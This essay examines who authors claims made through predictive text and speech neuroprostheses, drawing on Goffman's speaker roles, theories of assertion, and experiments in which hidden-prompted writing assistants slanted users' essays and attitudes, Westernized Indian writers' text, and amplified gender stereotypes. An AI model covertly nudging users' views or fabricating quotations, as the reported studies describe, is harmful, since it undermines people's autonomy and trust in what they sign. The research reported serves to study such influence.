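# Who authors a claim made through predictive text or a speech neuroprosthesis

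## What it means to author a claim, and the two technologies in question

Predictive text suggests words to someone who is writing. A speech neuroprosthesis, also called a speech brain-computer interface, records brain activity linked to speaking and turns it into text or audible speech for people who have lost the ability to talk. Both commonly rely on a language model, a system that learns from large amounts of text which words tend to follow which. When a person makes a claim through either technology, some of the wording, and sometimes some of the content, comes from the model. Who then counts as the author is a question in the philosophy of language and in ethics, and it matters in practice to anyone deciding whether to believe, quote or act on the claim.

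Two invented cases illustrate the problem. Nora is commenting online on her city's plan to close its centre to cars. She types "The city should close the centre to cars because" and stops to think. Grey text appears at the cursor: "it will cut pollution and bring shoppers back to local businesses." She presses Tab to accept the suggestion and posts the comment. She had been thinking about her daughter's asthma. She had no view about the shops until she read the suggestion, though the point seems reasonable to her.

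Martin has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that progressively destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. He is paralysed, and strangers cannot understand his speech. Electrodes in his brain pick up activity as he tries to talk. One morning his device prints, then speaks aloud, "The night nurse missed my evening dose." His wife writes the complaint down, and the nurse's manager comes to ask about it. "Missed" differs from "mixed" by a single speech sound, but mixing a dose is quite different from missing one.

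### Animator, author and principal

In *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) divided the everyday notion of a speaker into three roles. The animator physically produces the utterance, with or without a loudspeaker. The author chooses the sentiments and the words that express them. The principal, in the legal sense, is the person whose position the words establish, "someone who is committed to what the words say". One person usually fills all three roles, and people assume this when they call somebody the speaker.

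Many established practices divide these roles between people. A clerk who reads a deposition aloud animates words that a witness composed and stands behind. A secretary may type a letter from dictation, in which case the manager is author and principal, or may draft it for the manager's signature, in which case the manager is only the principal. Goffman's essay "Footing" mentions the simultaneous translation of a speech that a ghostwriter wrote. The interpreter animates the speech, the ghostwriter is its author, and the politician who delivers it is responsible for its content. Even that division is approximate, because the interpreter chooses every word of the translation. *Interactive Footing* (2007) analyses a story in which a woman, Ann, repeats something her husband Don said. Ann speaks the phrase, but Don constructed it and has to answer for it.

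Audiences cope with such cases because something usually marks them. *The Fabricated Front* (Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra, 2026), a study of AI in the workplace, gives the example of a press secretary who delivers speechwriters' words on behalf of an office, from a podium bearing the presidential seal. Van Nuenen and colleagues argue that generative AI puts the same split between animator and author into ordinary emails and reports, where no such sign exists and readers assume that the sender wrote the words. The contrast is fair but easy to overstate, since Goffman warned that even in spontaneous talk people do not always speak their own words or hold the position those words express. Nora, for example, might have picked up the line about shoppers from a neighbour without any reader of her comment knowing.

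The person and the machine share Goffman's roles differently in the two cases. Nora animates her comment with her own fingers and becomes its principal by posting it. Its authorship is mixed, because she chose the proposal but the assistant supplied the reasons and their wording. In Martin's case, the machine does much of the animator's job, since the voice comes out of a loudspeaker. He chose to complain, but whether he also chose every word depends on how the decoder, the software that converts recorded brain activity into speech sounds, words or audio, produced the word "missed".

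### What a claim commits its speaker to

Being the principal of a claim carries obligations. Philosophers call claiming that something is the case assertion, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* surveys their accounts of it. Some accounts are based on liability. Charles Sanders Peirce held that a speaker who asserts something accepts the penalties of social or moral law if it turns out false, unless there is a sufficient excuse. William Alston wrote that speakers knowingly lay themselves open to blame. Other accounts are based on what the speaker must do after asserting. Robert Brandom holds that she is committed to defending the claim against legitimate challenges, and that hearers are authorised to claim whatever follows from it. John MacFarlane allows her, where appropriate, to pass a challenge on to another asserter whose testimony she relied on. If she can neither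 defend the claim nor pass the challenge on, she must withdraw it, and under MacFarlane's retraction rule she must also withdraw it once it proves untrue. John Searle's account includes both elements, since the speaker must be able to give reasons and others may hold her publicly responsible for a falsehood.

Asserting a proposition may involve more than committing oneself to its truth. Peter Pagin argues that a person can solemnly declare herself committed to the truth of a proposition without asserting it, though defenders of the commitment view dispute his example. For questions of authorship, it is enough that asserting a proposition commits a person to its truth.

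Suppose a shopkeeper replies to Nora's comment by asking how she knows that shoppers will come back. She is now obliged to look for evidence or withdraw the claim. It is doubtful that she can pass the question to her writing assistant, since MacFarlane's clause requires another asserter, and it is far from clear that text-prediction software asserts anything. Her commitment also depends on her wording. "I think" and "probably" weaken it, and "surely" strengthens it, so if the assistant offers "will" where Nora would have written "might", accepting the suggestion commits her to a stronger claim.

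On Alston's account, a speaker takes on liability knowingly. If Martin was trying to say "mixed", the attempt did not make him liable for "missed", however clearly the loudspeaker pronounced it. He becomes liable if he notices the word and lets it stand.

### Three questions inside one word

"Who authored this claim?" may mean who caused the words to appear, whose view they express, or who has to answer for them. Goffman's roles do not match these questions one to one, because his principal is both someone "whose beliefs have been told" and someone bound by what the words say. A person can be bound by a statement without believing it.

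In *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech*, the bioethicists Maslen and Rainey (2020) give examples in which a person holds the view that some words express without being their source, or is the source without holding the view. Someone who exclaims "you took the words out of my mouth" embraces content that another person produced. Conversely, a speech device might voice an intrusive thought exactly as it ran through the user's head, so that the user's brain caused words the user may want nothing to do with. Maslen and Rainey use "ownership" for the relation between a person and content that represents them, and distinguish it from responsibility for producing the utterance. Accountability, in the sense of being the person others may require to justify or correct a claim, can fall on someone who is not the source of the words and does not hold the view. A minister has to correct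 a wrong figure in a speech even if a ghostwriter put it there and the minister never believed it.

People who use AI at work already worry about these things separately. Van Nuenen and colleagues analysed 1,250 interviews with professionals, coding them for issues that included voice (whose stance the words convey) and provenance (who can stand behind the result). Voice was at least potentially an issue in 66.4% of the interviews with the general workforce and 30.4% of those with scientists. For provenance, the figures were 44.2% and 75.2%. One scientist reported that about half the time the AI supplied quotations that do not exist, which ruled out sending an application to reviewers who know the field. The provenance figures are less reliable than those for voice, because a language model did the coding and agreed with human coders least on provenance. Even so, the reversal fits the idea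 that sounding like oneself and being able to defend a text are different concerns, and that a job can make one matter far more than the other.

### What a language model contributes

A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of words. During training, a program adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next word across a very large body of text. Given any opening, the trained model then produces a probability for each word that could come next. Multiplying these probabilities along a sentence gives a probability for the whole:

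P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Here w₁ is the first word, and P(w₂ | w₁) is the probability of the second word given the first. Many current models use pieces of words instead of whole words, but the arithmetic is the same.

A writing assistant uses these numbers to propose text. It selects a likely next word, adds it to the existing text, and repeats until it has a phrase to show. A decoder can use the same numbers to rank candidate sentences. If the brain signal fits "missed" and "mixed" equally well, but the model gives the sentence with "missed" twenty times the probability of the other, the decoder will print "missed". The probability the model gives a sentence before the decoder uses any brain signal is called the language model prior.

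The model enters the two cases at different moments. Martin's decoder works from a recording of his attempt to say something in particular. Nora's assistant has only the text on her screen, and it can offer her a reason before she has found one of her own. In both cases, the probabilities reflect what is usual in the training text and whatever a developer has added by further training or instruction, not whether the sentence is true or whether the person believes it. For a co-writing experiment in *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to take sides on whether social media is good for society, and its suggestions favored the side it was given.

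### From spelling correction to drafted replies

Writing tools differ in how much of the text they supply. Spelling correction supplies the least. If Nora types "polution" and the software corrects it, she had already chosen the word. Next-word prediction supplies a little more. After "it will cut", her phone might offer "pollution", "traffic" and "costs", and she taps one. An inline suggestion, the kind she accepted, is a continuation at the cursor that may run to a clause or more, and the user accepts it with a single key press. A drafted reply supplies the most, because a language model writes the whole answer for the user to select, edit or reject.

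Bhat and colleagues write that text-entry systems long offered typically one to three words, and that designers avoided longer suggestions because people need time to read them and choose. Some studies found that even autocorrection and word prediction could make writing performance worse. Short ready-made replies and longer single phrases came later, and large language models then encouraged designers to treat the assistant as a partner in writing. According to Bhat and colleagues, inline suggestions are now the most common way for AI text to enter people's writing. In their own set-up, a suggestion typically appeared after the writer had paused for about two seconds, which is often when a writer is deciding what to say.

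Along this scale, the unit that the person judges grows from a letter to an entire answer, and the system becomes more likely to supply content as well as wording. Length is only a rough guide to influence, though, because a one-word prediction can change "might" to "will", while a four-sentence draft reply may match exactly what the user had in mind.

### Speech neuroprostheses and the people who use them

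People who use speech neuroprostheses can no longer control their speech muscles, most often because of ALS or a brainstem stroke. So far they are few, and nearly all are volunteers in clinical studies. Performance has varied widely. *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication*, a scoping review, includes the case of a 36-year-old man with a brainstem stroke whose implant decoded full sentences at a median of 15.2 words per minute, with roughly one word in four wrong.

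The fullest record of daily use comes from a man with ALS, known as T15, who was 45 when he joined a trial in 2023. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues report in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (2026) that he used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present, and kept a full-time job. Words appear on a screen as he tries to say them, and a synthetic voice modelled on his voice before the illness can read the finished sentence aloud. He produced 183,060 sentences this way, at an average of 56 words per minute. In the paper's supplement, he estimates that he sends twenty to thirty one-line messages a day and a few longer ones. He attributes most of the completely wrong sentences to "my obsession about trying to get the exact right word".

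In September the implant company Paradromics (2026) announced that its first participant, a woman in her sixties with motor neuron disease and some remaining speech, had answered open-ended questions and talked with her grandchildren by phone. Her first free sentence was "Okay, I have a lot to say." The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026) describes November results from the University of California, Davis, whose researchers also work with T15. In those results, a system turned a 46-year-old man's brain signals directly into intelligible speech, and a 58-year-old trained singer managed a musical scale. The article presents the field as moving from demonstrations towards everyday usefulness.

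Maslen and Rainey compared speech neuroprostheses with predictive texting when the devices were still largely a prospect. They noted that a person texting sees the predicted words in a draft and has to press "send" before anything counts as communication. They expected synthetic speech, by contrast, to come out continuously, with no draft. T15's system reduces that difference because he can read a sentence on the screen before the voice speaks it, although anyone else looking at the screen can read it too.

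A larger difference is how much each user loses without the machine. Nora can ignore every suggestion and lose a few seconds. Before the implant, T15 managed 6.3 words per minute when typing letter by letter with a head-controlled mouse, and 6.8 through expert interpreters practised at understanding his speech. At those speeds, Martin's seven-word complaint about the nurse would take him about a minute, compared with about eight seconds with the implant. The interpreters also mediated his speech, since they had to work out which words he meant. In *The ethics of speech ownership in the context of neural control*, Freudenburg, Berezutskaya and Herbert (2024) find merit in the argument that AI assistance increases users' agency by widening what they can communicate, even though it adds a possibly biased layer of interpretation to the signal. If someone in Martin's position refuses that layer,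 he may be unable to say most of what he wants to say.

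## How inline suggestions change what people write and think

Nora's suggestion appeared because she stopped typing. When a writer pauses for long enough, an inline assistant sends the text to a server that runs a language model. The assistant that Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) built for *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* waited 750 milliseconds before sending the text. Its grey suggestion appeared about a second and a half after the writer stopped, because the request and the model's response took time. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) cut the wait to 100 milliseconds because people in earlier studies had complained about slow loading.

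The server adds instructions, which the writer never sees, to the writer's words before passing them to the model. Agarwal and colleagues told the model the essay's topic and asked for continuations of at most ten words that would make sense at the cursor. In the notation used earlier, the model then calculates P(next word | instructions, text so far), so a developer can make one kind of continuation more probable by rewording the instructions, without further training.

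A writer can dismiss the grey text by pressing Escape or continuing to type. The editor used by Jakesch and colleagues revealed its suggestions letter by letter, with small random delays, so that they looked like a co-writer's work. It continued until it had offered at least two sentences, and participants accepted them a word at a time. Anything the writer accepts becomes part of the text that the server sends next time, so once Nora has kept the line about shoppers, the next suggestion will probably be about local businesses too.

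Writers pay very little attention to most suggestions. In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the 65 people who wrote with AI saw 12,015 suggestions and accepted 1,476, or about one in eight. They dismissed more than two thirds of the rest within half a second, perhaps without reading them. Although participants rejected most suggestions, suggested text made up 53% of the average Indian participant's essay and 42% of the average American's.

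### An assistant with hidden instructions

Writers cannot see the instructions, so a developer can use them to make an assistant opinionated, with suggestions that favour one side of a question. Earlier experiments had found that such assistants led people to write slanted restaurant and film reviews. Jakesch and colleagues asked whether an opinionated assistant could also change what people wrote about a public issue and what they thought about it afterwards.

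The researchers recruited 1,506 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Each participant saw a mock-up of a Reddit discussion and wrote at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. The researchers picked this topic because people had mixed views on it and were willing to deliberate. They randomly assigned 507 participants to write without an assistant, 508 to write with one whose suggestions favoured social media, and 491 to write with one whose suggestions criticised it.

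The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-3, which the researchers steered with two hidden prompts. The first came before everything the participant had written and instructed the model to explain why social media is good, or bad, for society. But when a participant argued firmly for the other side, the model's suggestions supported that side instead. The server therefore also inserted a second prompt just before the participant's latest sentence, asking for one more sentence in support of the intended view. Independent raters found that 86% of the complete sentences the assistant suggested supported the intended view, compared with 62% when the participant had begun the sentence and the model only finished it.

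Without an assistant, 28% of sentences argued that social media is good for society, compared with 45% with the favourable assistant. Using logistic regression, Jakesch and colleagues estimated that the favourable assistant raised the odds of such a sentence by a factor of 2.04 (95% confidence interval 1.83 to 2.30). The critical assistant had nearly the same effect in the other direction, with a factor of 2.0 (1.79 to 2.24). Because these factors compare odds, they do not mean that twice as many sentences matched the assistant's slant.

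Haste played a part, perhaps because paid participants pressed Tab to finish sooner. On a scale from −1 (social media is bad) to 1 (it is good), posts written in under 160 seconds moved 0.38 towards the side the model's suggestions favoured. Posts that took four to six minutes, ample time for five sentences, still moved 0.20. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any words from the assistant and accepted only 11.5% whole. The remaining quarter were mixed, typically starting with the participant's words and ending with the model's. About one participant in four accepted no suggestions, while one in ten let the model write more than three quarters of the post.

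After writing, participants answered a survey that included the question "Overall, would you say social media is good for society?" Of those who had written unaided, 35% said yes, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. The effect size, d, was 0.22, meaning that the gap between the two groups' average answers was 0.22 times the spread of answers within them. For the critical assistant, d was 0.19. Both effects are small. If one person were picked at random from the favourable-assistant group and one from the unaided group, the first would have the more favourable opinion about 56% of the time, counting ties as half, where 50% would mean no effect.

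People's writing shifted more than their beliefs. The same measure was about 0.5 for the opinions in the posts, more than twice the figure for the survey. Some participants evidently posted claims that leaned further towards the model's side than their own views did.

Few participants noticed the slant. Among those whose opinion the assistant supported, only 10% disagreed that its suggestions were "balanced and reasonable". Among those it contradicted, 30% disagreed and 52% thought the suggestions were balanced. Between a fifth and a third of participants said that the assistant had inspired or changed their argument. Jakesch and colleagues call this kind of influence latent persuasion. A writing tool can shift opinion by making some views easier to express than others, much as a pre-ticked box on a form affects what people choose, whereas a conventional persuader composes a message for an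 audience. The slant in their experiment was deliberate, but a model might also acquire one by accident, without its developer knowing.

The researchers did not ask for participants' opinions before the task, because people who have just stated a view may feel bound to stick to it. Instead, they asked afterwards what participants had thought beforehand, but by then the assistant had affected those recollections. The comparisons between groups still hold because participants were randomly assigned. The breakdowns by whether the assistant agreed with the participant are less reliable, because they depend on these recollections.

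### A baseline, a list of arguments and a warning

Four of the five researchers who worked on that experiment later studied the question again with new colleagues, more topics and a baseline. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with a total of 2,582 people. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both experiments and includes an interview with the lead author.

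In one experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. Some wrote unaided. Others received autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour testing. The rest had no autocomplete but read a fixed list of the arguments the AI had produced before writing their essays. In the survey that followed, the researchers mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones to disguise what they were studying.

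People who had used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people who had written unaided, a difference of roughly an eighth of the scale's range. The shift in the social media experiment was similar, at about a tenth of the range, although the two experiments used different questions and scales.

The list of arguments had less effect than the assistant. If the change came only from reading convincing arguments, the list should have worked as well. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that the assistant influences people partly by leading them to work slanted points into their own writing.

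About 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its words, but their attitudes shifted too. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that mere exposure to the suggestions may therefore be enough to shift attitudes, "even if people resist using them". But participants chose whether to accept suggestions, so those who accepted none may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as how much they already knew about testing or how quickly they typed.

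The other experiment filled the gap left in 2023. It recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before the writing task, so the researchers could measure how far each person moved. Participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. This time the assistant ran on GPT-4, and its suggestions leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. In an example from Scientific American, a participant writing about whether the death penalty should be legal might see a suggestion arguing that it should not. People who wrote with the assistant moved from their earlier position towards the AI's, while the control group did not. Because the suggestions leaned in both directions, a general shift to the left or right cannot explain the result.

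The researchers also tried to prevent the shift by telling some participants before the task that the assistant was biased, and telling others immediately afterwards. Neither measure reduced it. Williams-Ceci had expected at least the advance warning to work, because in research on misinformation such warnings can give people a kind of "immunity", as she put it in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*. The experiment could have missed a small benefit, since it was spread over four topics and several groups, but the result is evidence against the idea that the influence works only because people are unaware of the slant. Williams-Ceci suspects that a warning might have to appear beside the suggestion while the writer is reading it.

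### Reactive writing

Surveys can show that attitudes changed, but they reveal little about what happens between a writer's pausing and accepting a suggestion. To study this, Bhat and colleagues interviewed 19 people immediately after they had written about social media with an opinionated assistant. The interviewer played back a reconstruction of each session, stopped it where a suggestion had appeared, and asked what the participant had been thinking. One participant, a trained writer, had paused to compose the next thought when a suggested sentence appeared, and described the effect this way: "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence."

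In classic accounts of writing, writers first search their memory for what they know about the subject, then settle on an idea and put it into words. But in the interviews, a suggestion often arrived before the writer had finished thinking, and the writer turned to judging it. Several participants said that checking whether they agreed with a sentence took less effort than coming up with one. Their standards were also low. One kept suggestions because they "didn't contradict" what was coming next. Another had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but ended up with a list of harms, because the critical suggestions "weren't wrong".

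After accepting a suggestion, people often edited it to make it their own. They shortened it, swapped "however" for "but", or added an example from their own lives. One participant removed "overall" from "overall, social media is good for society" because they were unsure that the benefits outweighed the harms. The edit weakened the claim, but the claim still came from the model. Bhat and colleagues call this pattern reactive writing, in which the writer mainly evaluates and extends ideas from outside.

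Nora's comment fits this description. When she might have asked herself why she wanted the centre closed, she was asking whether a sentence about shoppers was reasonable. It was, so she posted it without mentioning her daughter's asthma.

Rejecting a suggestion did not always remove its influence. One participant who disliked social media noticed that the suggestions were positive and decided not to use them, but still felt an urge to argue against them. The participant's argument was then a response to a subject raised by the suggestions. This may partly explain why the warnings in the later study failed. A warned writer watches for statements that seem wrong, but most suggestions end up in a text because the writer agrees with them.

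The participants mostly felt in control because they could reject or rewrite anything. "I have my free will, I hope," said one, who also admitted to drifting from an initially neutral position. They controlled which suggestions they kept, but not which ideas the assistant offered or left out.

Bhat and colleagues analysed 1,291 writing sessions to see whether the same pattern held on a larger scale. The sessions came from the 2023 experiment, with incomplete records and extreme cases removed, so the analysis helps explain that experiment but does not replicate it. A language model sorted the suggestions and the participants' text into twenty topics. Both the suggestions and the essays focused on addiction, bullying and loneliness when the assistant was critical, and on global connections and news and learning when it was favourable. People writing with either assistant covered a narrower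 range of topics than people writing alone.

When participants had seen at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in their essay were 3.97 times as high (95% confidence interval 3.65 to 4.23), and the odds that they wrote about it in their own words were 1.65 times as high (1.50 to 1.82). Some of this association must arise because the writing also influenced the suggestions. An assistant continues what the writer has begun, so someone who starts a sentence about loneliness is likely to get a suggestion about loneliness. The differences between the groups are better evidence of cause, because participants were randomly assigned to their assistants.

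The time people took also fits the interviews. Participants got 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5% sooner, in roughly 250 seconds instead of 269. Suggestions were on the screen for about 110 seconds of a typical session. Bhat and colleagues calculated that this would have been about 72 seconds if participants had paused the way people writing alone did. The difference suggests that participants spent at least 37 seconds, and probably more, evaluating the suggestions.

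### Why attitudes change

None of these experiments isolates the mechanism. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that hers were not designed to, and listed three candidates: cognitive dissonance, self-perception and biased scanning. Jakesch and colleagues also considered new information, and Bhat and colleagues compare the assistant's effect to agenda-setting, the power of news media to influence which issues people think about. The explanations lead to different predictions:

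| Explanation | How it would work | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive dissonance | The writer has put down something at odds with her opinion, feels uncomfortable and adjusts the opinion to match | Change mainly among people who disagreed with the model, wrote its view anyway and felt free to refuse |
| Self-perception | The writer infers what she thinks from what she has written | Change mainly among people without firm views, in proportion to how far their text moved |
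| Biased scanning | Reasons for one side are fresh in the writer's mind when she answers the survey | Change even without accepted text, fading as other reasons come back to mind |
| New information | The writer learns of a reason she had not considered and finds it convincing | Similar change from reading the same reasons in a list |
| Agenda-setting | The writer considers the aspects of the issue that the suggestions raise and neglects the others | Change in the topics covered, and in the overall verdict, without a change of mind on any single aspect |

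New information cannot be the whole explanation if the list of arguments had less effect than the assistant. But part of the assistant's advantage might come from better timing of the same information. A suggestion arrives when the writer needs something to say and fits the sentence she is working on, while a list read beforehand is easy to skim and forget. Jakesch and colleagues also argue against the information explanation on the grounds that a writer persuaded by good reasons should shift gradually, whereas posts favoured the model's side from the opening sentence onwards. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a suggestion can appear before the writer has finished her first sentence, and because what people wrote is an imperfect guide to when they changed their minds.

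Cognitive dissonance theory predicts that people who write an essay against their own opinion will change their minds more if they chose to write it than if somebody told them to (Sleegers et al., 2024, *When Replication Fails*). When researchers in 39 laboratories repeated the classic experiment, writing against one's own view did shift attitudes, but freedom of choice made no difference. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, the researchers say the results cast doubt on whether this type of experiment provides robust evidence for the theory. The finding relevant to writing assistants is that writing something can change what a person thinks, whatever the reason.

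Other details are also hard to reconcile with dissonance as the main cause. People who disagree with the assistant should feel the most discomfort, but they used less of its text. In the 2023 experiment, they wrote 72% of their sentences entirely by themselves, compared with 59% among people whose opinion the assistant supported.

The change among people who accepted no suggestions fits biased scanning and agenda-setting best, since neither requires anyone to adopt the model's words. Self-perception is still possible, because people also wrote more of their own sentences on topics the assistant had raised. A participant who never pressed Tab could therefore have written a slanted essay and inferred their own views from it. Biased scanning and agenda-setting are hard to tell apart with the existing data, because both involve the writer thinking about one part of the issue. A follow-up survey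 a few weeks later would help, because reasons that were merely fresh in the mind should have faded by then. An experiment that showed people suggestions but gave them no way to accept any would also help.

How a suggestion changes a writer's mind affects how far the resulting claim belongs to her. Suppose Nora still believes a month later that closing the centre will help the shops. If the suggestion gave her a reason she considered and found sound, she is in much the same position as someone who heard it from a neighbour. If she believes the claim because she once posted it, she can answer the shopkeeper no better than when she pressed Tab.

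### Culture, gender and style

Agarwal and colleagues recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, all lifelong residents of their own country, to write in English about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and to write an email asking a boss for leave. Some received suggestions from GPT-4o and others did not. The researchers had considered telling the model to make American suggestions, but they left the instruction out after a trial in which it made Western ones anyway, unless the text already contained something Indian. It often suggested pizza or sushi for the favourite food, and it suggested Christmas for the festival.

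With these suggestions, the Indian participants wrote more like the Americans. The suggestions changed both what they wrote about, such as which foods they named, and how they described Indian food and festivals, which they tended to present from a Western point of view. Both groups wrote faster with AI, with the average time per task falling from 278 to 180 seconds for Indians and from 232 to 161 for Americans. But the Indians had to accept more suggestions for a comparable gain, and they edited suggestions in more of their tasks. The sample is small. Indians who do paid research tasks in English may also know American culture better than most Indians do, in which case the experiment probably understates the difference.

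*Contaminated Collaboration* (Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chat assistant's gender stereotypes carry over into what people write. In the study, 123 university students each wrote a career plan for a person described in a short biography. The biographies came in pairs that differed only in name and pronouns. Some students worked alone, while others consulted a chat assistant whose hidden instructions were either neutral or stereotyped. Among students working alone, the share of sentences using language of independence and achievement was 12 percentage points higher in plans for men than in plans for women. The gap was 24 points with the stereotyped assistant and 3 with the neutral one. Nearly all of the widening came from plans for women, which used less of this language.

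Hossain and colleagues also discuss an earlier study in German, by Wambsganss and others, which found no bias in students' AI-assisted peer reviews. The assistant in that study had shown no measurable bias to pass on. Using suggestions to counter people's existing biases seems harder. In Baumler and Daumé's *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), people wrote stories with predictive text, and stereotypes persisted even when the model suggested single words that went against them. A suggestion of a word or two leaves the writer to supply most of the thought, and Baumler and Daumé note earlier evidence that paragraph-length suggestions influence opinions more.

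### Limits of the evidence

In the experiments on attitudes, researchers slanted the assistants on purpose, and in 2023 they had to reinforce the slant throughout the text because the model's suggestions kept following the writer's own view. Ordinary assistants are rarely slanted so strongly. Participants were paid to write a minimum amount on an assigned subject, and the researchers measured their attitudes in the same session, so whether the change lasts for weeks is unknown. Jakesch and colleagues thought that the change in their own experiment was "likely transient" and no greater than the effect of ordinary advertising. But each participant used the assistant only once, whereas people use real ones every day, and millions of them may be using the same model. A single session cannot show whether the effects of repeated exposure would add up or people would learn to ignore the suggestions.

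Jakesch, Bhat and Naaman worked on all three of the main studies, and the topic analysis reuses data from 2023, so agreement between these studies is weaker support than the same result from an unconnected laboratory would be. The evidence from other settings is mixed. *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which a model's advice changed people's judgements even when they knew it came from a machine. It also cites work suggesting that ordinary conversation with a model that hasn't been instructed to persuade can have an effect too small to detect.

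The more ordinary models favour one side without being told to, the more these results matter for everyday writing. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) tested six widely used models before the Swedish election in September, asking for speeches, letters, opinion pieces and other texts on 107 policy proposals. When the request did not call the proposal a good or a bad idea, xAI's Grok wrote mostly one-sided support for 50 of the 107 proposals. OpenAI's GPT model did so for 2 and wrote mostly balanced text on 77. No model wrote mostly against any proposal.

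That tally probably reflects the requests more than the models. One request the researchers counted as neutral was for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, although anyone who follows it will argue in favour. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) similarly criticises such tests in general for mostly measuring, in writing tasks, whether a model follows instructions. Comparing models on the same requests is more informative. On a scale from −2 (against) to 2 (in favour), Grok averaged 1.2 on requiring health care and education staff to report undocumented migrants, while the other five models averaged almost exactly zero. Grok also took more conservative positions than the others on deportation and legal gender. Bruinsma and colleagues found no statistically reliable tendency for any model to side with one party over another. Another language model did the scoring, and human coders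 had not yet finished checking it.

Models can also set such leanings aside when the task calls for it. Pradhan and colleagues gave six current models 220 contested questions and first forced each to pick a side. When then asked to argue for a given side, all six argued either side at nearly full strength, with almost no trace of their own pick. The leanings appeared when a user asked for help with a decision. On public policy, three models largely followed the user's view, one argued for its own, and two mostly declined to reach a verdict.

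An inline suggestion is more like the request for an argument, because the writer has usually taken a side by the time the grey text appears. In the 2023 experiment, even a model with hidden instructions to take one side suggested text for the other when participants argued firmly for it, until the researchers added a second instruction. An ordinary assistant, with no such instructions, would probably match Nora's side too. Once she had typed that the city should close the centre "because", it was unlikely to suggest a reason to keep the centre open. But it could still influence which of the many reasons for closing it she gave. Agarwal and colleagues found this sort of influence with a model they had not slanted, which suggested pizza to people in India who were about to name a favourite food.

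## What a writer's approval of AI text shows

Nora read the grey suggestion, found it reasonable and posted it under her own name. On a common view, that makes the comment hers, because someone who reads a text, changes whatever she dislikes and puts her name to the result has made it her own, wherever the words came from.

There are good reasons to think that approving a text makes it the writer's own. A columnist keeps her byline after an editor has rewritten her opening, and a politician answers for a speech someone else drafted, because both could have refused the words. A skilled helper may even state a view better than the person who holds it. One participant in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023) saw no need to label AI text "as long as the person using the AI reviews the text" before sending it.

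Formal rules on authorship require more than approval. Draxler and colleagues summarise the criteria of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, under which an author must contribute significantly to the work, draft or critically revise the text, approve the final version and take responsibility for it. Because these criteria concern scientific credit, they don't determine whose opinion a paragraph expresses, but they do treat approving a text and contributing to it as separate conditions.

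### Testing approved text on readers

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether approved text represents the person who approved it. It reports five preregistered studies in the United Kingdom. In the main study, 1,501 adults each gave their opinions on three political propositions from a pool of 100. For each proposition, the writer rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons as bullet points, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. The researchers gave the rating, the bullet points or the paragraph, chosen at random, to Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT, which produced another paragraph. The writer then edited the AI paragraph until it reflected their opinion, and said which of the two paragraphs they would rather use to explain that opinion to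 someone.

A separate group of 10,017 readers, who did not know AI was involved, rated the paragraphs on 29 attributes of the text and its writer. Röttger and colleagues define distortion as the difference between readers' impressions of a writer's own paragraph and of the AI paragraph with that writer's edits. Writers had a good chance to catch distortions, because they had put their view into words before they saw the model's version and had been explicitly told to correct it. The main analysis also left out the 15.7% of cases in which the writer preferred their own paragraph.

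Writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and most of their edits were minor. In 63% of cases they preferred the AI paragraph to their own. Both paragraphs already existed, so choosing the AI one saved them no work. In 52.1% of the cases where they preferred the AI paragraph, or about a third of all cases, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own did.

To readers, the AI paragraphs made the same people seem 4.5 points more extreme in their political opinions, 7.8 points more confident, 9.6 points more optimistic and 3.7 points less angry, on scales from 0 to 100. Readers also rated the paragraphs 23.4 points more informative. The odds of a reader placing the writer in a higher category were 5.3 times as great for education and 4.4 times as great for income. The average shift in extremity is modest, but all three models shifted readers' impressions in largely the same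 directions, so the errors would not cancel out across many users.

Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions with what the writers had reported about themselves on the same questions, and found that AI assistance made the impressions less accurate. They made this comparison because the AI paragraph may be more accurate than unaided text. Some people hold firm views but write haltingly, and readers of their unaided text would underestimate them. Some of the writers who said that the AI had captured their opinion better may still have been right. But their approval is weak evidence, because they already knew what they meant when they judged the paragraph, and readers had only the paragraph.

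### How a hesitant writer comes to sound certain

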